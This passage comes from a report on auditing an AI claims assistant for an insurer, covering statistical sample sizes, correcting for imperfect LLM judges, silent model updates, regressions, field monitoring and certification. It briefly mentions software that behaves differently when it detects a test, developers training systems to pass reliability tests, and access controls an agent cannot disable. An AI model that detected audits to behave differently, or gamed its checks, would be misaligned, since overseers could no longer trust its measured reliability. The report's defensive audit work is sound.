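Suppose the auditor examines n claims and finds no failures. If each claim fails independently with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

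(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 claims without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent takes 299 claims without a failure, and showing that it is at most 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

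A rule that allows no failures needs the smallest sample, but it is hard on good systems. An assistant that fails on 1 claim in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 claims without a failure. The auditor can allow some failures by examining more claims. If the rule allows c failures, n has to be large enough that an assistant with a true rate of 1 per cent would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

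Σ C(n, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summed from k = 0 to c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n claims fail.

| Failures allowed | Claims needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99% |

All four rules protect the insurer about equally well against an assistant that fails on 1 claim in 100. The larger samples mainly protect the vendor, and each extra claim means paying two handlers to assess it. The criterion uses 1,049 claims as a compromise, which is enough for an assistant with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent to pass almost every time.

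An assistant with six failures would not pass, but the auditor could not conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate was above 1 per cent. That would take at least 17 failures. The report should therefore give the number of failures as well as the verdict, so that the insurer can distinguish a product that narrowly failed from a bad one.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. An assistant with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single attempt. If the vendor could take the test ten times with new samples and publish only the best result, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent. The criterion should limit the number of attempts, or at least require the vendor to disclose them all.

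A sample that is large enough for customers as a whole may be too small for one group. If customers who speak English as a second language submit 5 per cent of claims, the sample will include about 52 of theirs. Even if none of those fail, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is 5.6 per cent. To test a requirement of 1 per cent for that group, the auditor would need a separate sample of at least 299 of its claims.

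### Failure rates too low to test

The insurer might also want to limit severe violations, such as disclosing a customer's medical records, to 1 in 100,000 claims. The auditor would need about 300,000 claims without a violation, by the 3/n rule. A branch that processes 200 claims a day would take more than four years to process that many.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first one.

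Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a repaired program's reliability from the failures found and fixed so far. These models shorten the test, but not nearly enough. For one experimental program, a model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. The claims assistant is a fairly good example. The auditor could replay 300,000 old claims on many copies at once, but couldn't ask two handlers to assess them all. A program can, however,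 search every log for access to another customer's file. Very low failure rates are therefore easier to test when a computer can recognise the failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

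t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of lasting as long again. Applied to claims, the formula gives an assistant with 299 clean claims a 50 per cent chance of handling the next 299 without failure, and about a 3 per cent chance for the next 10,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion failure-free hours, or begin with very strong reasons to trust the system.

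The vendor might offer its record as such a reason. Suppose its eight earlier products all met their targets. Under Littlewood and Strigini's simplest assumptions, the chance that the next will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. This assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is hard to establish for software. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a good record with a long test increases confidence, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

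The insurer would do better to remove the assistant's ability to commit the severe violations. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent control that checks each action and that the agent can't disable. The insurer's database could refuse every request for a file other than the current customer's, and the auditor could then concentrate on trying to defeat that control. Such attempts find weaknesses much faster than testing with ordinary claims does, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the auditor has deliberately made the cases unusual.

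### Repeated runs are not new tasks

An auditor can make a test look larger by running each task several times. Suppose the assistant processes each of 300 files five times, for a total of 1,500 runs. If it fails on a file once, it is more likely to fail on it again, so the runs provide less information than 1,500 different files would.

A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. With m tasks, k runs per task and a correlation ρ between the results of two runs of the same task, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

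m × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, this gives 1,500/3.4, or about 441. More repetition hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of runs on these 300 files would be equivalent to only 300/0.6, or 500, independent runs. An auditor who wants to estimate a failure rate should spend the budget on new files, but repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency.

If all 1,500 runs succeed, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate, while treating them as equivalent to 441 independent runs gives about 0.7 per cent. But a test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the value of 0.6 would have to come from another source. A cautious auditor would count only the 300 files, which gives an upper bound of 1 per cent.

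The UK's AI Security Institute notes that evaluators often overlook this nesting of runs within questions and of questions within subjects. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The insurer needs generalized accuracy because it will never receive exactly those 300 files again. This figure is more uncertain, since another selection of files might have been harder. NIST found pairs of language models that might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

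NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. It applied them to 22 language models and three benchmarks. A group of the language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The averages alone would have hidden that these models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but that their results varied more from one table question to another. Mixed models often give more precise estimates than simple averages do, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

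The system can also fail on different insurance claims for the same reason, so the sample sizes in the table, which assume that failures are independent, may be too small. An auditor who finds several failures with the same cause should report this and give a wider margin of uncertainty.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Handlers are expensive, so the auditor may want a language model to judge the proposals. Two figures describe such a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of successes that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is θ, the rate the judge reports will be

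observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of claims and has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The corrected failure rate is 0.03/0.78, or about 3.8 per cent. Among 1,000 claims, about 38 are real failures, of which the judge catches 31 and misses 8 (the counts don't sum exactly because of rounding). It also flags 19 claims that the assistant handled correctly.

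The failure rate this judge reports wouldn't be enough to show whether the assistant meets the 1 per cent threshold. Even a perfect assistant would appear to fail on 2 per cent of claims, and one exactly at the threshold would appear to fail on 2.8 per cent. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to detect a difference of less than one percentage point and know the judge's specificity very precisely.

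That precision requires many human labels. If the auditor estimates specificity from 100 correct proposals and the judge wrongly flags two, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. With 5 per cent of claims flagged and a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the corrected failure rate would range from about 6 per cent to below zero, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the specificity estimate for one film catalogue rested on only three human labels.

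*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the defects. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10 per cent could mean a true rate of 29 to 56 per cent. The paper offers this range only as an illustration, since it measured sensitivity for patterns of defects, not single turns of a conversation. It concludes more firmly that a reported rate near zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

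*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a better judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Compared with human labels on 164 pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times and varied the judge's error rates each time. Resampling whole papers allowed for similarities among comments on the same paper, but the analysis still assumed that the judge made errors at the same rates across more than 65,000 pairs. A judge for the claims assistant might do well on burst pipes and badly on slow leaks, so the auditor should check it on both.

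*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval for the corrected rate and shows how to divide the human checks between failures and successes to narrow it. Another method, PPI++, starts with the human assessments. Suppose handlers find failures in 3.5 per cent of 400 claims, while the judge flags 4.5 per cent of the same claims and 5 per cent of a further 10,000. The judge's higher rate on the larger set suggests that it is slightly worse, by half a percentage point. PPI++ adds some or all of that half point to the handlers' figure, using the proportion that reduces the uncertainty most, which gives a result between 3.5 and 4 per cent.

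With either method, the handlers must not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

### What the auditor has to see

Waltersdorfer and colleagues define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records to answer concrete questions. The auditor should therefore start with the questions and then ask for what is needed to answer them. The table shows how the answers depend on access.

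| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The vendor's summary of its own tests | What the vendor reports |
| Queries to the assistant | How often its visible answers fail on the auditor's cases |
| Queries, logs and version records | Also whether it broke rules on the way, and which version did so |
| All of these, plus the development data | Also whether the vendor had already used the test cases |

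The version record has to cover prompts, policies, tools and workflows as well as the language model. Pan and colleagues include these because a change to any of them may mean that earlier results no longer apply. They also say that an agent's logs should connect the task and configuration, the information and tools the agent used, the permissions checked, any human intervention, and the effects outside the system.

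Such records are often missing. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Recording everything would create a privacy problem, since logs of insurance claims contain private information. Waltersdorfer and colleagues advise collecting only what the audit questions need.

The auditor also needs permission to send the same file many times, which tests of consistency and robustness both require. The vendor should switch off any feature that stores and reuses answers, because it would make the assistant look perfectly consistent.

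Sometimes the vendor can't provide full access because it rents the language model from another company. Pinacho-Davidson proposes combining a black-box evaluation of the model with a grey-box evaluation of the application. In the black-box evaluation, the auditor tests the model only through its inputs and outputs. In the grey-box evaluation, the auditor also knows the application's users, rules and business setting. Together, these let the auditor estimate how often the claims assistant fails on a sample of claims, but they give little basis for predicting how the assistant will behave on claims unlike those in the sample.

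Confidentiality causes a similar problem, and cryptography can solve part of it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. A vendor could prove that the approved model produced a certain output while keeping the model secret. The paper tests its system on models far smaller than a modern language model and recommends full proofs for audits on demand. The proof shows only which model ran, so the auditor still has to check whether the output was right.

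### Who chooses the test cases

A vendor that chooses all the test cases can pass by leaving out the hard ones, even without intending to cheat. Its engineers may pick files they understand, which are likely to be those on which they have already improved the assistant. They may also have tried twenty versions of the assistant on the same 500 files and kept the one with the best score, which would be partly due to luck.

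The auditor can avoid both problems by sampling claims that arrive after the vendor has fixed the version, because nobody can have tuned the assistant to them. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the test data secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models that developers have volunteered. It uses data the developers haven't seen and an environment they can't access. Its initial tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it wouldn't help the insurer directly, but an auditing firm could use the same arrangement.

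The vendor should still have input, because its engineers know where the assistant is weak and which files it was not designed to handle. The auditor can test the cases they suggest and report the results separately from those of the random sample, since adding or removing unusually hard files would distort the sample's failure rate.

Software can also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's emissions software was found to do in 2015, so the auditor should mix the test claims with ordinary ones where possible.

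### Do better metrics mean better reliability?

The defence annex takes its five tests from CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, which also gives a reason to doubt audits built on general metrics. It summarises a Stanford University team's research on more than 500 image models that identified animal species, classified cancer in medical images, or recognised types of land use in satellite images. The team scored the models on the five tests, then changed the training data, model design and training procedure to see which metrics improved.

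Almost every change improved only one metric. For example, adding edited copies of images to the training data affected performance on slightly different images, but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar images. CSET infers that properties nobody measured, including performance in real use, might not improve either.

The same thing could happen with the claims assistant. Suppose it fails on 30 claims in 1,000, and blurred photographs cause 2 of those failures. The vendor could make it almost immune to blur and advertise a much better robustness score, but the insurer would still see 28 failures in 1,000.

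The study did find an exception. Models pre-trained on large, general datasets improved on the metrics together, apart from a small loss of accuracy on familiar images. Models pre-trained on images and text together did best. The criticism can still apply to today's language models, which all begin with general pre-training, because pre-trained models can also improve unevenly. Recent agents, for example, became better calibrated, but their discrimination on GAIA didn't improve. Pre-training may raise performance overall without making later improvements on one metric carry over to others.

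A better reply is to distinguish proxy metrics for reliability from a direct count of failures. A robustness score is useful to the insurer only if it helps predict failures on real claims. The criterion for the claims assistant counts those failures on a random sample of the insurer's own work. If a new version has a lower true failure rate by that measure, it is by definition more reliable for that job under those conditions. CSET's objection then applies to whatever the criterion leaves out, such as storm damage or a kind of failure nobody thought to define.

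General metrics are still useful for finding the causes of failures and for testing conditions that are rare in the sample. The vendor can check how useful they are by comparing the scores of several past versions with the failure rates that handlers later recorded. If versions with better robustness scores didn't fail less often, the insurer should stop treating the score as evidence of reliability.

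Even a direct measure can mislead if the vendor trains the assistant to pass the test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems, which would create a false sense of security. Using new test claims for each audit makes it harder to train for the test. The choice of metrics can also be manipulated. *New Paper*, a blog post about the Princeton study, explains that the researchers settled their list of metrics before running the experiments so that the results they expected couldn't influence it. They accept that the list is still partly subjective.

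CSET argues for deciding which properties matter for each use of an AI system, rather than applying a single test of reliability to every system. For the claims assistant, the insurer would probably choose the failure rate on ordinary claims, calibration, and performance on poor photographs, and set a separate threshold for each. The assistant should have to meet every threshold, however well it scores on any one property.

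## How changes and field use affect an audit result

An audit result applies to one configuration of a system under stated conditions. If the claims assistant passes its audit in March, the insurer has evidence about the version in use and the claims arriving that month. By June the vendor may have replaced the language model, and customers may be sending different claims. Pan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to retest whatever a change affects.

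### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the changes a provider can make into three layers. The model layer covers further training and compression that makes a model cheaper to run. The system layer covers the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), safety filters, document retrieval, tools, and the routing of requests between models. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Governance rules mostly concern the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

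The insurer can also change the assistant without changing its software, by rewriting the policy so that the assistant has to retrieve new clauses. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows the procedure and makes a mistake, even though no single component seems to have failed.

Even a frozen system can become less reliable because of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the right answers to them. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to rapid ageing. Its example is a model that classifies the mood of social media posts and begins to misclassify them as slang changes. Similarly, if builders raise their prices by 15 per cent, the claims assistant may start to propose amounts that are too low.

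### Updates that break correct answers

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured how model updates affect unchanged tasks. Language models graded how relevant passages of text were to search queries, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. They kept the prompts and data fixed while changing the model version. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades on the 2019 data from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent with another, which splits each judgement into several questions.

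The researchers also counted regressions, which are judgements that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong. With the first prompt, the update to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions on 28.0 per cent of judgements. The paper describes this figure as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but it matches the reported accuracies only if it is a share of all judgements. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong about half of the judgements its predecessor had got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but had regressions on 5.7 per cent of judgements. Even the minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused regressions on 2.3 per cent.

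These figures cover only one kind of task, but that task matters to auditors, who may use a language model as a judge. An auditor who corrects for the judge's errors has to remeasure its error rates whenever the model's version changes.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that the update makes wrong. Suppose the old claims assistant decides 970 of 1,000 claims correctly, and an update repairs 25 decisions and breaks 15. Accuracy rises from 97 to 98 per cent, but the negative flip rate is 15/970, or about 1.5 per cent. If all 15 fall under one policy clause, handlers may miss them because they have learned to trust the assistant on that clause.

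Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers flip. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on code and hard mathematics. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of tasks back to the old model, but this clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight. Auditors therefore can't use such a signal to avoid rerunning the tasks.

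A product can also get worse because of changes outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in spring 2026 to three such changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem with that instruction, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3 per cent drop on one of them. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the problems.

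### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without a matching public disclosure. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a possible example. It tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those from an August test. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation.

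A model's name often doesn't identify a fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all offered dated or versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system in service was the one covered by the published safety evaluation. Six also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so the insurer's contract should include permission to test.

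Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the deployment's contents. An auditor who records the hash can later check whether the deployment has changed.

Outsiders can also look for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints from 10 providers with hourly requests for over four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to a single token (a word or part of a word). It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters anyone can download. Two providers declined to give details when asked.

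### Update opacity

Disclosing an update doesn't guarantee that users understand it. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", in which users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. This can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because users can't get it in time, or because they find it too technical or too long to use.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users learn from experience where a system is dependable and where it needs checking. After an update, that experience may no longer apply. If developers announced every change, users would have trouble noticing the important ones, but without any announcements their expectations would be outdated. Stopping all updates would leave the system unable to adapt as the world changes.

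They propose a threshold instead. The provider measures a set of properties m at deployment (time t₀) and again after each update (time tᵢ), calculates the distance Δ between the two sets, and notifies users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

The rule applies to updates that stay within the limits of the original assessment. Changes beyond those limits would require a reassessment or a return to the old version.

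In one hypothetical example, a system helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. The provider retrains it after a hospital network upgrades its scanners. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. If a doctor who doesn't know this makes a harmful decision, the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. A short notice on the screen could warn doctors that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ.

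The threshold works only if someone chose the right properties to measure. If the provider tracked only overall accuracy, the stroke update would probably not trigger a notice. Comparing each version with the original catches small changes that add up, but it could keep triggering notices after users have adapted, unless the provider resets the baseline. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test how such notices affect users.

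### When to retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require a logged disclosure. In a reliability audit, the amount of retesting should depend on how much of the earlier evidence the change undermines. The table gives a reasonable way to divide changes on this basis for the claims assistant.

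| Change | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor moves to a newer language model | Full |
| Instructions | A new sentence asks for shorter reasons | Replay of all stored test claims; full if decisions change |
| Tools | The policy database returns dates in a new format | Claims that use the database, injected faults and file permissions |
| Retrieved documents | The insurer rewrites the clause on slow leaks | Claims under that clause, with new answers from handlers |
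| Users | The web form opens to small businesses | A new sample from that group |
| World | Builders raise their prices | A random sample of recent claims |
| Requirement | The insurer cuts the €50 margin to €30 | No new runs; the auditor rescores the stored proposals |

A change of instructions needs a broad replay because its effects are hard to confine, as the instruction about short messages showed.

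*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on two sets of tasks. One stays the same, so that versions are comparable, and the other is new and reflects changed conditions. The framework measures the difference between consecutive versions as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or referring the matter to a person. This measure misses changes within a type. If the assistant proposes €1,500 instead of €900, both outcomes are payments.

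The auditor can instead count any difference in the decision, amount, cited clause or files opened. The failure rate then can't rise by more than D, the share of claims with a difference, because a claim that the assistant handles exactly as before will have the same pass or fail result. If the auditor replays 1,049 randomly chosen claims and finds no differences, D is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A partial retest may then be enough for claims of that kind.

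Some differences will occur without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which an unchanged model version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions. The auditor should therefore run the old version twice to measure how much its answers vary.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block any update that fails such tests until someone reviews it. A gate protects the insurer only if the old version remains available, and a silent update by the provider would bypass it.

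### Field monitoring and reliability growth

Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring systems in use with a method from engineering called FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. For the claims assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The insurer records the number of claims that each version handles.
2. Handlers reassess a random sample of claims without seeing the proposals, while software watches for unusual inputs, tool calls and referral rates.
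3. An analyst classifies each failure by cause and severity, for example as a misread estimate or an unauthorised action.
4. The vendor makes a repair, such as retraining the model, rewriting an instruction or restricting a permission.
5. The insurer compares the failure rates before and after the repair.

Suppose handlers reassess 800 claims from March and find 16 failures, 10 of them involving slow leaks. The vendor then rewrites the instructions on slow leaks. The handlers reassess another 800 claims from June and find 8 failures, 1 of them involving a slow leak. The overall failure rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement is about −0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The drop in slow-leak failures from 10 to 1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

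The vendor chose slow leaks because they caused many failures in March. An unusually high count tends to fall even if nothing changes, so a second sample of claims from March would give a fairer starting figure. There may also have been fewer slow leaks in June, so the insurer should compare failures per slow-leak claim.

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate per unit of exposure as engineers find and remove the causes of failure. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the last. Yu and colleagues found regressions, however, so the insurer can't assume that each release will be better. Pan and colleagues would also treat each lasting change an AI system makes to itself as a repair that needs independent testing.

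Incident reports alone can't show reliability growth, because calculating a rate also requires a count of uses. If customers report twice as many wrongful refusals as in the previous quarter, but the assistant handled four times as many claims, the reported rate has halved.

### Trends in the Californian self-driving records

Pan and colleagues looked for reliability growth in the 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company they fitted the model

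expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. For example, if β is −0.072, each month's rate is about 7 per cent lower than the previous month's. The standard errors in the table allow for extra variation in the monthly counts, and the last column is calculated from β and its standard error.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Standard error | Monthly change (95% interval) |
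|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Cruise and Pony AI show clear improvement by this measure. Waymo's result depends on how the researchers calculate the uncertainty. In a standard Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Under this model, Waymo's trend has a standard error of 0.011 and is 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual cut-off of 1.96. But the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what the model predicts. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 to account for this raises it to 0.016, which puts the trend only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep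 monitoring rather than report progress.

Waymo may still have improved, because its interval over the two years is compatible with a change in the rate between a 70 per cent fall and a 27 per cent rise. Zoox's flat trend is also weak evidence of no improvement, because its cars had driven relatively little.

The adjustment allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. Changes in routes or in the fleet may have caused it, and they could also create a trend even if nothing was repaired. A company that moved its cars from busy city streets to quiet suburbs might seem to have made them more reliable.

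A disengagement is only a proxy for failure because it often depends on a person's judgement. A cautious test driver may take over before the car has done anything wrong, while an inattentive one may miss a real error. A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to intervene less. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state's new rules drop disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old requirement also left out cars operating under deployment permits, according to the department. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. This is closer to a count of failures, but it still misses errors that nobody responds to, and the new figures won't be comparable with the old ones.

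The insurer would face the same problem if it counted handlers' corrections as failures. Handlers who grew tired or came to trust the assistant too much would correct it less often, and its measured failure rate would fall. Having people reassess a random sample without seeing the assistant's proposals avoids this.

### Continuous and periodic audits

Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe most AI audits as manual, laborious and done only once. They favour continuous auditing, an idea from finance in which software regularly checks a system and assesses its risks, but in 2024 they considered the methods immature.

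In a periodic audit, experts can examine difficult cases, question the requirement and notice missing records. The audit is expensive because two handlers have to assess every sampled claim, and it can't detect anything that happens afterwards. If a lasting fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it will have been present for six months, on average, by the next yearly audit.

Continuous checks can find some faults within hours, but they miss failures that software can't recognise, such as a wrongful refusal in a well-written letter. They also raise false alarms. A daily check that gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of days will produce about 18 a year, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could optimise for a fixed set of test prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts.

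Frequent testing can be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites a project that ran benchmarks continuously on five language model services and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Requests for a single token are far cheaper, but they show only that something has changed, not whether the system fails more often.

The insurer could run cheap change detection every hour, replay its stored claims whenever it learns of a change, and order a full audit every year and after each new model. It would still need handlers to reassess claims, because drift can raise the failure rate even when the software hasn't changed. With 20 reassessments a day, a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent would add only about three failures to a week's sample, so the insurer would probably need several weeks to be sure of it.

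## What existing audits and certificates check

An insurer that doesn't want to pay for its own audit of the claims assistant may ask the vendor for a certificate instead. Before relying on it, the insurer needs to know what was examined and by whom. Some certificates cover how the vendor works, and the vendor can earn them without anyone running a claim through the assistant. Some legal declarations of conformity rest entirely on the vendor's own checks.

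### Audits of processes and tests of systems

A process audit examines how an organisation works. An auditor might check whether the vendor has a written procedure for testing new versions, whether staff followed it for the last ten releases, and whether anyone investigated complaints. A system test examines what the assistant does, for example when it processes 1,049 randomly chosen insurance claims.

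The main international standard for process audits of AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which covers a vendor's management system for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg data sheet.

Neither standard produces a failure rate for the assistant. A standard that has to suit hospitals, banks and toy makers can't define what counts as a failure in handling a water-damage claim, and an auditor who checks procedures has no reason to count wrong proposals.

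Suppose two vendors hold a management certificate. Each has a procedure that requires a test of 500 claims and a manager's signature before every release. One vendor allows up to 5 failures and the other up to 25. If both always follow their procedures, an auditor may find no fault with either, even though one vendor's assistant may fail five times as often as the other's. The auditor could ask the second vendor to justify its limit, but would then be judging the vendor's reasons, not the assistant's performance.

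A process audit provides some evidence that a system test can't. The test covers one version and one period, while the audit gives the insurer some reason to expect that the vendor will also test the next version and keep the logs. The audit can also examine safeguards against failures too rare to appear in a sample, for example by checking who can change the database's access rules. Ideally the insurer would have both, but if it could afford only one before buying, the test would answer its question about reliability more directly.

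### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems themselves. They must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.

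The article also covers systems that continue to learn in use. Their developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. For example, if handlers mistakenly approved some of the claims assistant's underpayments, and the assistant learned from past payments, it could learn to underpay similar claims.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

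*Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no checks from those that need judgement in context. The yes-or-no checks include whether there is evidence of cybersecurity tests and whether an alert system warns people when performance drops. Judgement is needed to decide whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use, whether robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios, and whether the system performs reliably in real conditions.

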